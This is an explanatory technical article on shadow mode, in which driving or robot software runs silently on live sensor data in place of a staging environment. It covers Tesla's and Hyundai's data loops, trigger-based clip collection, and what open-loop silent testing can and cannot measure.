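# Shadow mode in automated driving and robotics: running a policy silently as a substitute for a staging environment

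## What a staging environment does, and why robots lack one

Shadow mode is a method of testing the software that drives a car or moves a robot. The software receives live sensor data and continuously computes what it would do, but its outputs never reach the steering, brakes or motors. Someone else, usually a human driver, controls the machine while an onboard computer logs the actions the software would have taken. Developers also call this silent testing, passive testing or ghost mode. Tesla has used the name shadow mode publicly since 2016.

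Developers want shadow mode because robots lack a staging environment, which most other software has. A company that changes its online shop can first test the change on a copy of the shop, where mistakes don't affect customers. Nobody can copy a city's traffic to test a car in the same way. Shadow mode is only a partial substitute, because the software never acts and developers therefore can't observe what its actions would have caused.

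### Staging and mirroring

Programmers call the copy a staging environment. TechTarget's entry *staging environment* defines it as a nearly exact replica of the production environment, the system that real users depend on. The replica needs the same configuration of hardware, servers, databases and caches. Developers test the parts of a new version separately before moving it there. The team then runs smoke tests to check that the essential functions work at all, lets people try the software as its users would, and rechecks old features that the change might have broken before deciding whether to release it.

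A staging environment is useful because the new version of the software can act in it. In a staging copy of an online shop, the new version can take an order, charge a dummy card and reduce the stock count. If it charges the card twice, no customer loses money, and the team can restore the database, correct the code and rerun the same order as many times as it likes. Later orders are checked against the reduced stock count, so a tester sees both what the software does and what happens as a result.

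No staging environment copies production perfectly. TechTarget notes that heavy traffic may be impractical to simulate, a configuration mismatch can let a defect through, and a slow fault such as a memory leak may not appear before the test ends. Real requests also arrive in combinations that testers did not think of.

Traffic mirroring deals with that last problem. Istio, an open-source system that routes requests between the parts of a networked service, supports it. In an example from its documentation, a rule sends every live request to version 1 of a service and a copy to version 2, with "-shadow" added to the host name on the copy. Version 2 processes the copy, and the system discards its response. According to Istio, the copying happens outside the critical path of the live request, so the user's reply does not wait for version 2. Cane (2026), a practitioner's account, ranks this among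 the safest ways to test production changes. Engineers still have to make sure that version 2 cannot write to the live database or send real emails.

*Shadow mode deployments*, by the engineer nlathia, describes a customer support team that had trained text classifiers to decide when a customer should get an automated answer. The training data consisted of old conversations with unreliable labels, and the team did not trust the classifiers enough to switch them on. So it ran them on live conversations and logged their decisions without sending any automated answers. Staff then judged a sample of the decisions by hand. Within days the team knew the classifiers' precision (the share of their decisions to send an answer that were correct) and recall (the share of cases needing an automated answer that they caught).

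Shadow mode worked here because the customer had written the message before the classifier ran, and a person could judge the classifier's decision without knowing what the customer did next. Whether automated answers would lead customers to solve more problems themselves was a separate question that nlathia left to a later A/B test, in which only some customers get the new version.

### When the answer changes the next question

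This arrangement fails for chat services. Pan's *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing* describes a team that mirrors live traffic to a new language model, finds its answers as good as the old model's, releases it to a few users and sees its user-facing metrics collapse within a day. The story is an illustration, with no named company or data, but the mechanism is sound. If the new model's first answer were slightly vaguer, a user who saw it would ask a follow-up question or give up. During the mirrored run, however, users see only the old model's answers, so the second message in the log is a reply to the old model. Pan concludes that such a run cannot measure the new model's effect on the user experience.

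Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on longer conversations with language models, put the distinction formally. In a static test the designer fixes a set of pairs (*h*ₜ, *y*ₜ), each a conversation history and a target answer, and the model's response has no effect on what comes later. In an interactive setting the next input depends on the response:

*q*ₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | *h*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

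Here *h*ₜ is the history up to turn *t*, *r*ₜ is the model's response, and *q*ₜ₊₁ is the user's next message, drawn from a probability distribution conditioned on both. Mirroring always supplies the *q*ₜ₊₁ that followed the old version's response. If the user would have sent the same message whatever the response, mirroring loses nothing. Otherwise, the user's messages after the first turn depend on the old version's responses rather than the new version's.

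People who build tests for chat systems constantly run into this problem. If a test plays recorded user questions one after another, and the model's first reply differs even slightly from the reply in the original conversation, the next question may no longer make sense. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken assistants, calls this conversation drift. To avoid it, the benchmark supplies the whole conversation history and scores only the final reply.

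That avoids nonsense but does not reproduce the live result. *TurnFlow* (2026) compared the methods on 200 matched cases. Models passed 35.0% of them when answering a frozen set of user turns and 32.5% when the test supplied the dialogue and scored the last reply. Both rates were lower than in live conversation with a simulated user who reacted to the model. A fixed script that disclosed the facts turn by turn seems to have made the task easier than a live conversation. Swapping in user turns from another model's conversation shifted verdicts in both directions. A tester therefore cannot correct a replayed score by subtracting a known error.

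Mirroring works poorly when a system's outputs affect its later inputs. It fails for a chat service, even though the service has no moving parts, because each reply affects what the user writes next. A silent run can test a car's pedestrian detector well if nothing acts on the detector's labels, because the labels then don't change what the camera sees next. Driving is much harder to test this way, since every steering movement changes the next camera image and often changes what other drivers do.

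### Roads, wards and kitchens

The chat team can test its new model easily. Pan suggests showing it to a small share of real users or having another language model play the user. If the model does badly with real users, a few people have an annoying conversation.

In *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars*, Utesch, Brandies and colleagues contrast driving with chess and Go, where the playing field is well defined. They write that each situation on the road is unique and any error can cost lives. Developers therefore can't build an exact replica of the road for testing or count on mistakes being harmless. They also can't reset a situation and try again. If a car brakes late at a crossing, nobody can put the cyclist back in the same place, at the same speed and with the same intention to turn left, to test the next version.

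A hospital ward has the same difficulty, though events unfold more slowly. Nurses change their routes when a delivery robot blocks a corridor, patients reach out for it, and giving medicine to the wrong person cannot be undone. A kitchen is a milder case, because a laboratory can build a mock one, let a robot arm make mistakes in it all day and reset it every evening. But the mock kitchen does not contain the particular family, the toddler on the floor or whatever somebody left on the stove, which are much of what a home robot would have to cope with.

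Developers make do with partial substitutes:

- Simulation gives the software a virtual road on which it can act, crash and start again, and the results are as good as the simulated sensors, vehicles and people.
- A test track offers a real car on real asphalt, with staged traffic in place of the public.
- Supervised driving lets the software control the car in ordinary traffic while a human watches and can take over.
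- Shadow mode keeps the ordinary traffic and gives up the acting.

Most programmes combine several of these. *EDGAR* (Karle, Betz et al., 2023) describes a research vehicle at the Technical University of Munich, built on a Volkswagen van. New code for it goes through component tests, replays of recorded scenarios and a full simulation before it reaches the road. One driving mode, which removes the software's limits on acceleration, is for test areas only. Such methods are often criticised for gaining one strength at the expense of another. *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Storms et al., 2024) finds that current approaches have trouble being valid, safe and fast all at once, and turns to silent testing for that reason.

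### The basic terms in one example

Utesch and colleagues give an example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. A human driver exceeds the speed limit and follows another car too closely. The car in front brakes, and the two nearly collide. Driving software has been running silently on board throughout, and the log shows that it would have driven more slowly and kept a safe distance.

The *policy* is the software, usually learned, that turns sensor readings into actions. The *operator* is the person or system that controls the machine while the policy is silent. In the version of silent testing that Wang developed at Darmstadt (*Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, 2021), an earlier automated system can also do the driving.

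The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the car had carried out the policy's action instead of the operator's. Utesch and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the near-collision would still have occurred, and claim only that the policy made the safer decision. That limited claim seems right, because the longer gap might have removed the danger, or a third driver might have pulled into it and braked.

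The log can't settle this because the test was *open-loop*, meaning it scored the policy's outputs in situations that those outputs did not affect. The policy may have computed a lower speed for a full minute before the near-collision, but the human kept speeding close behind another car, and each new camera image showed the road from that position. The policy therefore kept producing actions for a position that it might never have got into. In a *closed-loop* test, each action changes what the policy faces next. If the car slows, the gap grows, the next image shows the larger gap, and the driver behind reacts, perhaps by overtaking. Supervised driving is closed-loop, as are a simulation in which the policy controls the simulated car and the staging copy of the online shop, where the stock count falls.

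### Log replay, supervised driving and a confusing name

Shadow mode has two close relatives, and writers sometimes use its name for them.

In log replay, developers run a policy on recordings after the drive is over, usually on a server. This is also open-loop, since the policy's outputs cannot change what was recorded. A policy in shadow mode has to keep up with live data on the vehicle and encounters only the situations that arise during the drive. Log replay can test every new version on the same difficult minute, which no live drive can do. The Munich van has a setting in which the sensors and computers are on but the actuators are electronically disconnected. Karle and colleagues can use it to record data for later or to run the software in what they call ghost mode. The term "shadow mode" is used loosely, and *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes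 stepping driving software through stored data on a server as a kind of offline "shadow mode".

Confusing shadow mode with supervised driving is more serious, because in supervised driving the policy steers the car. *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!* (DeKort, 2019), a magazine article from the engineering society SAE, uses "shadow driving" for a human who cedes control to the system and watches how it performs. DeKort objects that this practice relies on the human reacting fast enough to prevent a bad outcome. That is a fair worry about supervised driving, but it doesn't apply to shadow mode, in which the driver always keeps control. Utesch and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing shadowing to the theory exam of a driving test and supervised driving to the practical exam.

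Tesla relied on the same distinction in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International printed in February 2018. Tesla wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing features in shadow mode, and that it had tested no car in autonomous mode on the state's public roads in the 2017 reporting year. As Tesla read the state's definitions, cars running silent software were not autonomous vehicles.

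Tesla had introduced the term to a wide public in October 2016. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that every new Tesla would carry the hardware for full autonomy and run the software in "shadow mode". The company wanted to use the data to learn which accidents the software would have prevented or caused had it been driving. Engineers in Germany were working on much the same idea, which they called passive testing. *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* (Koenig, Gutbrod et al., 2017) already treated as the central difficulty the fact that other traffic cannot respond to software that isn't driving, and proposed simulating that response.

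Tesla has since widened its use of the term. In a later letter to the same department, which Electrek published, Tesla uses shadow mode to mean both features that run in the background and data that cars send back about road situations the company wants for training. A car can send back this data without running a silent policy.

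## How shadow mode runs in a vehicle and what it records

Suppose someone is driving along a motorway at 100 km/h while a van comes down the slip road to join. The driver expects the van to wait and holds her speed. Software running silently on board predicts that the van will pull in ahead of her, and computes a slowdown. The van waits. The developer could use this mismatch to improve the software, but only if the onboard computer detects, saves and sends it.

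### From the sensors to the comparison

The silent software works from the same sensor readings as the car's active functions. Overview articles, such as *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving*, usually describe two designs for processing those readings. Modular software has separate parts: perception detects the van, prediction estimates where it will go, planning chooses a path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. End-to-end software computes the commands directly from the sensor readings. In both designs, the silent software's commands go into memory instead of to the actuators, the devices that move the steering and brakes.

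Shadow mode takes computing power, and it must not slow down the functions that the car is using. Su, a writer for the Chinese car-technology site 42HOW, interviewed managers at carmakers and suppliers some time after mid-2021 and found that many cars could not run it. Partly automated cars in China mostly relied on a perception chip from the supplier Mobileye, and carmakers could not run their own silent software on it. A carmaker that wanted shadow mode had to pay for a second chip in every car, so Su expected most to equip only a few vehicles. Nvidia's more open chips could handle both perception and shadow mode, but Su counted only two production models that had them.

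A comparator then checks the silent output against what the operator does. If *a*ₜ is the acceleration that the policy computes at time *t* and *b*ₜ is the car's actual acceleration, the comparator registers a disagreement when

|*a*ₜ − *b*ₜ| > *ε*

where *ε* is a threshold that the developer sets. Say the policy computes a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared for the van, while the driver holds her speed. A threshold of 1 would register the moment and a threshold of 2 would miss it. A low threshold also registers a great many trivial differences in driving style, which somebody then has to store and sort.

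Comparing only the final commands makes faults hard to locate. Su reports that shadow systems often work backwards from the trajectory while the control algorithm idles, and so misclassify a control fault as a bad decision. A perception fault can also look like a bad decision, because a good planner will brake if the software detects an obstacle that isn't there.

### Triggers and the ring buffer

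A car can't keep everything its cameras record, so the computer writes the data into a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new data continually replaces the oldest. When a trigger fires, the computer copies the most recent stretch of driving from the buffer to long-term storage and adds the seconds that follow. If it started recording only when the trigger fired, the clip would begin too late to show the van coming down the slip road.

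Hyundai's software subsidiary 42dot uses a similar recorder in its test cars. According to a Korean press report, 최 (2026), *사람 눈 대신 카메라가 본다…현대차 SDV 테스트카의 자율주행은*, it saves the 15 seconds before and after an unexpected event and sends them to a server over the mobile network. These cars are driving themselves, so this is not shadow mode, but the recording problem is the same.

Disagreement with the driver is only one possible trigger. In a 2021 talk at a computer vision conference, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described the data behind a new version of Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* reports 221 triggers, all written by hand. Some fired when the cameras gave inconsistent results or when camera and radar results didn't match, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need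 lidar* (2021). Others picked out situations that Tesla expected to be difficult, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on the roof. Su also describes a trigger that fires when the box the software draws around an object jitters by more than a set amount.

None of these triggers depends on what the driver does. They need perception software running in the car, but not a silent policy that decides how to drive. Su found that Chinese carmakers nevertheless tended to think of shadow mode only as a comparison with the driver. The technical head of one driverless-car company saved data whenever radar and camera disagreed, but didn't count this as shadow mode.

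The extra triggers are useful because comparison with the driver misses many perception faults. Suppose the detector loses the van for a few frames. The tracking software, which follows objects over time, may fill in the gap so smoothly that the planned speed never changes. Su reports that some companies look for sudden jumps between the detector's output and the tracker's, and save the data when they find one. This catches some of the hidden faults but requires a lot of manual work.

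### Upload, labelling and retraining

Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, an undated document for owners, says that "Fleet Learning" video clips are several megabytes each and that the company collects them only in limited scenarios. Battery power and connectivity can restrict what a car sends. Tesla also warns that the data may not capture an entire event, and that recording length, resolution and sampling rate are limited.

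Sending all of the video would be impractical. Tesla's 2021 training set contained a million ten-second videos and took up 1.5 petabytes, or about 1.5 gigabytes per video. At that rate, an hour of driving would produce 540 gigabytes. The training set also included labels, and perhaps less compressed images than the cars transmit, which might explain why its videos are hundreds of times larger than the clips in the disclosure. But even heavily compressed video from a million cars would be expensive to move and store, and nearly all of it would show nothing of interest.

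Privacy protections also limit the data a developer can collect and keep. Tesla makes Fleet Learning opt-in, and owners can switch it off in the car's data-sharing menu. The company says it keeps data only as long as a given purpose requires, for periods that vary by data type and local law. A developer therefore can't count on still having old footage to study a new question years later.

Once a clip arrives, engineers have to find out what went wrong. Su describes how, after an unexpected braking decision, they first check the perception output. If it contains an obstacle that was not on the road, perception is at fault. If perception was correct but the software expected a neighbouring vehicle to cut in and it never did, prediction is at fault, as with the van on the slip road. Much of this tracing is manual, and Su's interviewees complained that a large share of the uploaded clips turned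 out to be useless after the company had paid to transmit and store them.

Labelling turns the clip into training material. For perception, a label identifies each object and its position. Tesla produced its labels offline with human annotators, readings from the old radar, and neural networks far too large to run in a car. For prediction, the later part of the clip often provides the label, since it shows that the van waited. The developer adds the labelled example to the training set, retrains the software and sends the new version to the cars, where it runs silently again.

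Recorded clips are useful only if a company can work with them. Su reports that companies get value from the data mainly through simulation, but that few could build simulations from real recordings. Some carmakers that had advertised shadow mode later admitted that their data had "not been activated".

### A selected sample

The developer ends up with a collection of unusual moments. In mathematical terms, let *x* be a moment of driving and let *T*(*x*) = 1 when a trigger fires on it. Ordinary driving follows some distribution P(*x*), but the saved clips follow

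P(*x* | *T*(*x*) = 1)

Uploading filters the clips again. Owners who opted out send none, and cars with poor reception may send fewer, so remote roads could be underrepresented.

This selection mostly helps training, because the software learns very little from another hour of empty motorway. But it makes the software's driving harder to measure, because the developer can't work out an error rate from the clips alone. Suppose the archive holds 500 clips in which the policy slowed for a van on a slip road, but the van waited. The policy is bad at this if the cars passed 1,000 slip roads with a van on them, and very good if they passed a million.

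One remedy is for each car to count how often it meets a joining vehicle, since a count takes up a few bytes and a clip takes megabytes. Tesla's disclosure distinguishes video clips from telemetry and Autopilot data, which a car may generate continuously. A developer could also add a trigger that fires at random, to get a small sample of ordinary driving for comparison. A sample that small would probably still miss a rare fault that sets off no other trigger.

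### Who is driving, and what runs silently

Developers use shadow mode in three arrangements, which differ in what the silent output can be compared with.

In the arrangement described so far, the whole policy runs behind a human driver. This gives the developer a lot of driving to compare with, since people drive their cars every day. But the comparison is coarse. A human driver produces pedal and steering movements but no list of the vehicles she has noticed, so the developer can see that she held her speed but not whether she saw the van. The system also records harmless habits. One of Su's interviewees, the supplier scientist Cui Dixiao, described a driver who coasts to save fuel. If the silent algorithm doesn't choose its own fuel-saving mode at that moment, the system uploads data from perception, prediction and decision-making.

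A new version can also run silently while an older version drives the car. In its 2018 letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International printed, Tesla wrote that it compares silent features with its existing Autopilot as well as with human drivers. Two versions of the same software usually produce the same kinds of intermediate output, so the computer can compare their detected objects and predicted paths as well as their final commands. If only the new version predicts that the van will cut in, the difference appears directly in the log. Cui described using shadow mode in a related way, to check whether a new function works properly and whether it has side effects. However, the car needs enough computing power to run both versions at once.

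Finally, a developer can run a single module silently, most often perception. The module's output can be checked against other sensors, so the comparison depends much less on the driver. In 2021 Tesla wanted to remove radar from its cars and have a network estimate distance and speed from the cameras alone. TechTalks reports that Tesla installed the improved network in customers' cars, where it ran without issuing commands, and compared its output with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. The radar already fitted to cars was especially useful because it measured the distance and speed that the new network had to estimate.

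### Tesla's data loop in 2021

Karpathy's talk remains the fullest public account of how Tesla used these parts together, though it describes the company's practice five years ago. Dynamically Typed summarises the loop in six steps. Tesla deployed a model silently, observed its predictions, and adjusted the triggers to collect more of the situations it handled badly. Engineers turned the wrong predictions into unit tests, small automatic checks that every later version had to pass. They then added similar examples to the training set, retrained the model, and repeated the process.

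The team went through this loop seven times. It took four months to develop all the triggers, by TechTalks' account. The finished set contained a million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects, or about 6,000 labels per video. (An object gets a new label in each frame, so a handful of cars can account for thousands of labels.)

Repeating the loop helped because nobody could have written the right triggers at the start. Each silent run exposed faults that the previous one had not, or that the team had not thought to look for. For example, if the network lost track of cars carrying roof loads, engineers could write a trigger for roof loads, collect several thousand examples and check in the next round whether the problem was gone.

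Tesla's million training videos total about 2,800 hours, or ten seconds for each of the roughly one million cars it had on the road at the time. In its 2018 letter, the company had referred to "billions of miles" of driving data. Driving one billion miles at an average of 30 miles an hour takes some 33 million hours, more than 10,000 times the length of the videos. The two figures come from different years and measure different things, and the "data" from a mile of driving may be only a few numbers, so learning from billions of miles does not necessarily mean learning from billions of miles of video.

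### How much of the software runs silently

Tesla has never made clear how much of its driving software runs silently in customers' cars. Its 2016 announcement suggested that the full self-driving software would run this way in every new car. Its 2018 letter said only that "features" ran in the background. Its 2019 letter, which Electrek quoted, said "we may run features in the background".

Some of the independent evidence comes from owners who got into their cars' software. Electrek's 2017 article *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort* described how one such owner, known online as verygreen, found that the car's neural network could recognise construction zones. Autopilot offered drivers no such feature. Several owners had also noticed their cars uploading much more data than before. Electrek's own interpretation was that Tesla was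 using the fleet to collect difficult cases for training.

Owners' discoveries of this kind are good evidence that a piece of software exists, but much weaker evidence of how Tesla used it. An owner can inspect one car with one software version and measure how much data leaves it, but can't see what happens on Tesla's servers or whether other cars have the same triggers switched on. Finding a network that recognises construction zones doesn't show that the car also has a policy that decides how to drive through them. The software has also changed a great deal since 2017.

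Limited computing power is another reason to doubt that early Teslas ran a complete second driving system. Tesla said in 2017 that its vision network had to fit into "far less computing power than is typically used". A computer that could barely hold one network had little capacity left for a second system. Tesla later built a computer for this purpose, which weakens the argument for newer cars.

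There is strong evidence that Tesla has run perception networks silently and collected clips when triggers fired. The evidence is much weaker that it has run a complete policy that continuously plans a path and compares it with the driver's. The 2021 comparison with "the driver's behavior" doesn't establish this, because a developer can learn from a driver without running a planner. For example, if the driver brakes hard and the network has detected nothing ahead, the network has probably missed something.

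### Hyundai's version of the loop

At an investor day on 26 August 2026, Hyundai announced that it would collect data from its cars around the world and send software updates back to them, WardsAuto reports. It will start with one model, the Grandeur saloon, in South Korea. The executive in charge, Minwoo Park, previously worked on Tesla's Autopilot team, according to his Hyundai Motor Group profile. That may explain why the plan closely resembles Tesla's data loop.

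For now, much of the data comes from a small fleet of about 40 collection cars, which 42dot runs for more than 80 hours a week each. That makes at least 3,200 hours a week, more than Tesla's entire 2021 training set. But a 42dot manager said about half of the collected data comes from situations like steady driving in a straight lane, according to 김 (2026), in *카메라 8개로 서울 도심 뚫었다…"자율주행 데이터, 5년 내 경쟁사 추월"*. In November, Hyundai's head of automated-driving software told 황 (2026), in *"1%로 승부"···현대차, '데이터 플라이휠' 전략 고도화*, that only 1% of the data is worth learning from. On that estimate, a week of collection yields about 32 useful hours.

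To find the useful 1%, Hyundai looks for driving patterns such as hard braking and abrupt steering. This trigger needs only the pedal and steering signals, so it works in a car with no silent policy. The company also automatically selects situations that its model misidentifies or that are difficult for it to assess, and trains on those first, according to a second article from the September press day (최 (2026), *"자율주행없는 車 안팔린다"…현대차, 엔비디아 협업·아트리아AI 개발로 '투트랙'*). That selection requires running the model, but a developer can do it on a server after the drive. Hyundai could therefore run its loop without shadow mode in the strict sense. The event recorder in 42dot's test cars already works during active driving.

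The same article reports that Hyundai and its sister brand Kia sell more than seven million cars a year, and that their head of automated driving expects them to have accumulated more data than their competitors within five years of starting mass production. He also said that scale was only "potential" and that picking out the difficult cases mattered more. 함 (2026), in *"연 700만대 판매가 AI 학습 자산으로?"... 현대차가 자율주행 데이터 모으는 방법*, reports that the group expanded its data collection in November through a partnership with the car-sharing company SOCAR.

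Data from so many sources is only useful if it is compatible. Su had earlier reported that industry experts in China doubted that recordings from ordinary cars with cheap sensors could train software for driverless cars with better ones. Hyundai is standardising its sensors to address this problem. The Korea Times (2026) describes a "data union" that lets Hyundai, Kia, 42dot and the group's robotaxi company Motional pool their data. The first production cars in this programme, which use Nvidia's driving system, are due in the first half of 2028, and cars with 42dot's own software should follow in the second half of 2029.

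## What shadow mode can establish without acting

Shadow mode can answer a question about driving software if the correct answer doesn't depend on what the software does. A pedestrian standing at the kerb is there whether or not the policy would have braked, so a silent run can show whether the software detected her. It can't show whether the car would have hit her, because that depends on how the car would have moved under the policy, and someone else was controlling it.

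In symbols, let *Y*(*a*) be the correct answer if the car carries out the policy's action *a*, and *Y*(*b*) the correct answer if it carries out the operator's action *b*. A drive reveals only *Y*(*b*). The developer can use it to mark the policy's output if

*Y*(*a*) = *Y*(*b*)

Shadow mode can test pedestrian detection on a recorded image as well as live operation can, because no later action can change who was in the image.

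The condition applies to one scene at a time. Over a longer drive, a policy that kept closer to parked cars than human drivers do would get a later and worse view of anyone stepping out from between them. Shadow mode measures how well the detector works from the places where human drivers put the car.

### Perception

The developer still has to find out what the correct answer was. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), safety standards require manufacturers to argue that their software detects objects successfully, but mostly let them decide how to test this. People can label images by hand, but that is slow.

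Later images can often replace the human labeller. Tesla's patent *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements* uses the example of a lane line that disappears round a bend. As the car drives on, each stretch of the line comes into close view. Software selects the clearest view of each stretch over a period such as 30 seconds, combines these views with the car's recorded motion, and attaches the resulting three-dimensional line to the first image. The patent uses these labels for training, but a developer could also use them to score a silent detector, because the line's position doesn't depend on who is driving.

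A second vision system can also provide a reference. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) does this with a production lane-keeping system. The system is active, so this is not shadow mode, but the comparison would work just as well for a silent one. For every second of driving, the study compares the lane status shown to the driver with an independent system's confidence that it can see the markings. The independent system can be wrong too, so the study uses a latent-class model, which treats the true state as unknown and estimates how reliable the displayed status is. It then looks at seconds in which the car reports a lane but the other system has little confidence in one, and measures how the car's position in the lane varies afterwards when the driver is not in control. This last measurement would not be possible with a silent system.

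Wang and colleagues extended silent testing to perception, also using lane markings as the test case. They designed an architecture for silently testing a lane-marking detector, with metrics for judging its output. When they gave the detector adversarial images, made from an existing dataset to provoke mistakes, the metrics identified its corner cases, the unusual inputs on which it fails. This is decent evidence that the metrics can catch failures, but weak evidence about how often the detector would fail on an ordinary road, because the images did not come from a silent drive.

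The same team tested whole driving systems in field experiments where pedestrians crossed a road under more and less dangerous conditions. They ran several virtual vehicles from different starting states, so that one real crossing could serve as several tests. This helped them discover unknown unsafe scenarios, especially ones prone to false positives, where the software detects an object that isn't there. Silent testing suits such errors well because an empty stretch of road is empty for every virtual vehicle. It does not show how a pedestrian would have reacted to one of those vehicles.

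### Finding rare objects

Silent perception software is also good at finding things that a test fleet would rarely encounter. Suppose a bicycle mounted on the back of a car confuses the detector, and the developer has only a few hundred pictures of bicycles mounted this way. *System and method for obtaining training data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent with origins in 2018, describes how to get more.

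Engineers train a small classifier to recognise one particular thing, using the pictures they already have, perhaps a hundred or a thousand. The classifier takes its input from an intermediate layer of the neural network already running in the car. That network has done most of the visual processing by then, so the classifier needs little extra computing power. Tesla can send it to the cars without changing the core driving software. When the classifier's score passes a threshold, the car saves the image and uploads it with details such as location and speed. Another rule can limit collection, for example to once every 30 minutes. The patent describes a classifier for cobblestone roads that could start gathering images within minutes of reaching the fleet.

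Tesla used a similar method for stop signs partly hidden by leaves. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* reports that engineers noticed the problem partly because the boxes the software drew around these signs flickered. They trained a detector for partly hidden signs on images they already had, sent it to the fleet, and got back tens of thousands of new examples.

A larger fleet encounters rare objects much more often. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an object appears once every million kilometres. A test car that covers 100,000 km a year would encounter it about once a decade, while a million customers' cars, each driving 40 km a day, would together encounter it 40 times a day.

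However, the classifier finds only what it can recognise. If it misses every bicycle that hangs at an odd angle, the developer receives no pictures of them and doesn't learn of the gap. By checking the uploads, the developer can measure what share of them are correct, but not what share of all the bicycles the classifier found. Somebody also has to think of an object before training a classifier for it.

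### Short-range prediction

Predictions can be even easier to check than detections. If the software predicts that the car in the next lane will cut in within three seconds, the onboard computer can check three seconds later whether it did. Tesla's patent covers this case too, pairing a single image with the path the neighbouring car actually took. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) reports that Karpathy described a similar process to investors, in which the system learned to identify inaccuracies itself and then ran in shadow mode.

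The computer can run this check continuously, counting both false predictions and missed cut-ins without anyone labelling data by hand. If the fleet predicts 10,000 cut-ins in a week, 8,500 of them happen, and another 1,000 cars cut in without a prediction, then precision is 85% and recall is 8,500 out of 9,500, or about 89%.

This works as long as the other driver would have done the same thing whatever the policy did. That may not be true of the van on the slip road in the earlier example. The software predicted that the van would pull in, but the van waited, so an automatic check marks the prediction as wrong. However, the van's driver may have waited because the human driver on the motorway held her speed. If the policy had been driving, the car would have slowed and opened a gap, and the van might well have pulled into it as predicted.

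A developer can still test part of this case by having the software make two conditional forecasts, one for holding speed and one for slowing down. Because the driver held her speed, the developer can check the first forecast against the log, but not the second, which the policy would have relied on.

The policy's actions also have less effect on other vehicles over short periods and at greater distances. Drivers usually need about a second to react, so the van's movement over the next half second is nearly independent of what the policy does now. Over three seconds it may not be. A car already halfway across the lane line will probably enter the lane regardless, and a driver on the far side of a central barrier has no reason to respond. The developer should therefore report these clear cases separately from negotiated ones, such as merges and unmarked crossings, instead of averaging them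 into one score.

The sensors locate every object relative to the real car, so the software can't use those positions directly once the virtual car has drifted away from it. In a Darmstadt thesis, Wang recalculates the positions relative to the virtual car and treats the virtual car's lifetime as a key setting. The recalculation corrects the distance to another vehicle but can't show how its driver would have reacted to the virtual car.

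### Timing, hardware and regressions

Shadow mode can reveal most hardware and software faults, because they mostly don't depend on whether the policy controls the vehicle. If the cameras deliver 20 images a second, the software has 50 milliseconds to process each one, and the log records whether it kept up on a hot afternoon in heavy traffic. The log also records crashed processes, dropped images and faulty sensors. A memory leak too slow to show up in a short staging test can appear over months of use in a fleet.

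*Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, a safety case for an automatic emergency brake that detects pedestrians, explains that the car industry treats malfunctions separately from hazards in a system that works as designed. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers the other hazards, such as those from inadequate perception. Shadow mode can expose both kinds, but because it never sends the software's commands to the brakes, it can't show how quickly the brakes would respond or how well the cameras would work while the car's nose dips under hard braking.

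Shadow mode also makes it easy to look for regressions, which are things a new version does worse than the old one. Both versions process the same images, and people need to label only the images on which the versions differ. Suppose people label 1,000 such images and the new version is right on 700. The new version is better overall, but the other 300 are regressions, and if most of them show cyclists at dusk, the developer shouldn't release it. Mistakes that both versions make stay hidden, because the versions agree on those images and nobody labels them.

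A silent run can expose unneeded emergency braking before release, because the software's output doesn't affect whether the road ahead is clear. The run has to last long enough to include the conditions that trigger the fault. Tesla had a braking fault in October 2021, during a public test of its Full Self-Driving software. A Tesla recall notice from late that year, carried by RepairPal, describes emergency braking that could activate unexpectedly and stop the car suddenly. *Tesla's handling of braking bug in public self-driving test raises alarms* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) reports that the company had sent a fix to 11,704 drivers by 25 October.

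### An emergency brake in figures

Automatic emergency braking shows how one log can answer some questions well and others badly. All the figures in this example are invented. A developer runs a new braking system silently for 100 million km, during which it would have braked 200 times. Reviewers watch the clips and find no hazard in 150 of them. That makes

150 / 100 = 1.5 false alarms per million km

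This rate is well measured. The statistical uncertainty in a count is usually about its square root, here 12, so the 95% range is roughly 126 to 174 false alarms, or 1.3 to 1.7 per million km. The rate also passes the independence test, because an empty road would have been empty whether or not the car braked. The reviewers may still disagree about some clips, such as one of a child who ran towards the kerb and stopped.

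At that rate, someone who drives 15,000 km a year would experience a false stop about once in 44 years, and a million such drivers would together experience 22,500 a year.

The detection rate is much less certain. Five crashes occurred in the 100 million km, and the system would have braked before four of them. That is 80%, but with so few crashes the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to more than 99%. Narrowing it to about five percentage points either side would require about 250 crashes, or 5 billion km at this crash rate. *Vehicle-Conditional Split-Conformal Calibration for Risk-Budgeted Sub-Second Proxy-Triggered Vehicle Instability Warnings* calls the evaluation of rare safety-critical failures "fundamentally sample-limited" and points to stress testing as one response.

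The other 50 silent braking decisions came at real hazards. At most four of those hazards ended in a crash, so human drivers avoided a crash in at least 46. These near misses add information, but the developer can't simply add them to the four detected crashes in the calculation, because it knows about them through the system's reactions. If the system didn't react to a near miss, the log contains no braking decision for it, and the developer will find it only if something else marked the moment, such as the driver braking hard.

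A crash shows developers where in the data to look for a miss, meaning a hazard the system failed to react to. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The American road safety regulator NHTSA found from the car's data that the emergency braking system had given no warning and had not braked. That system was active, but developers find many of silent systems' misses the same way.

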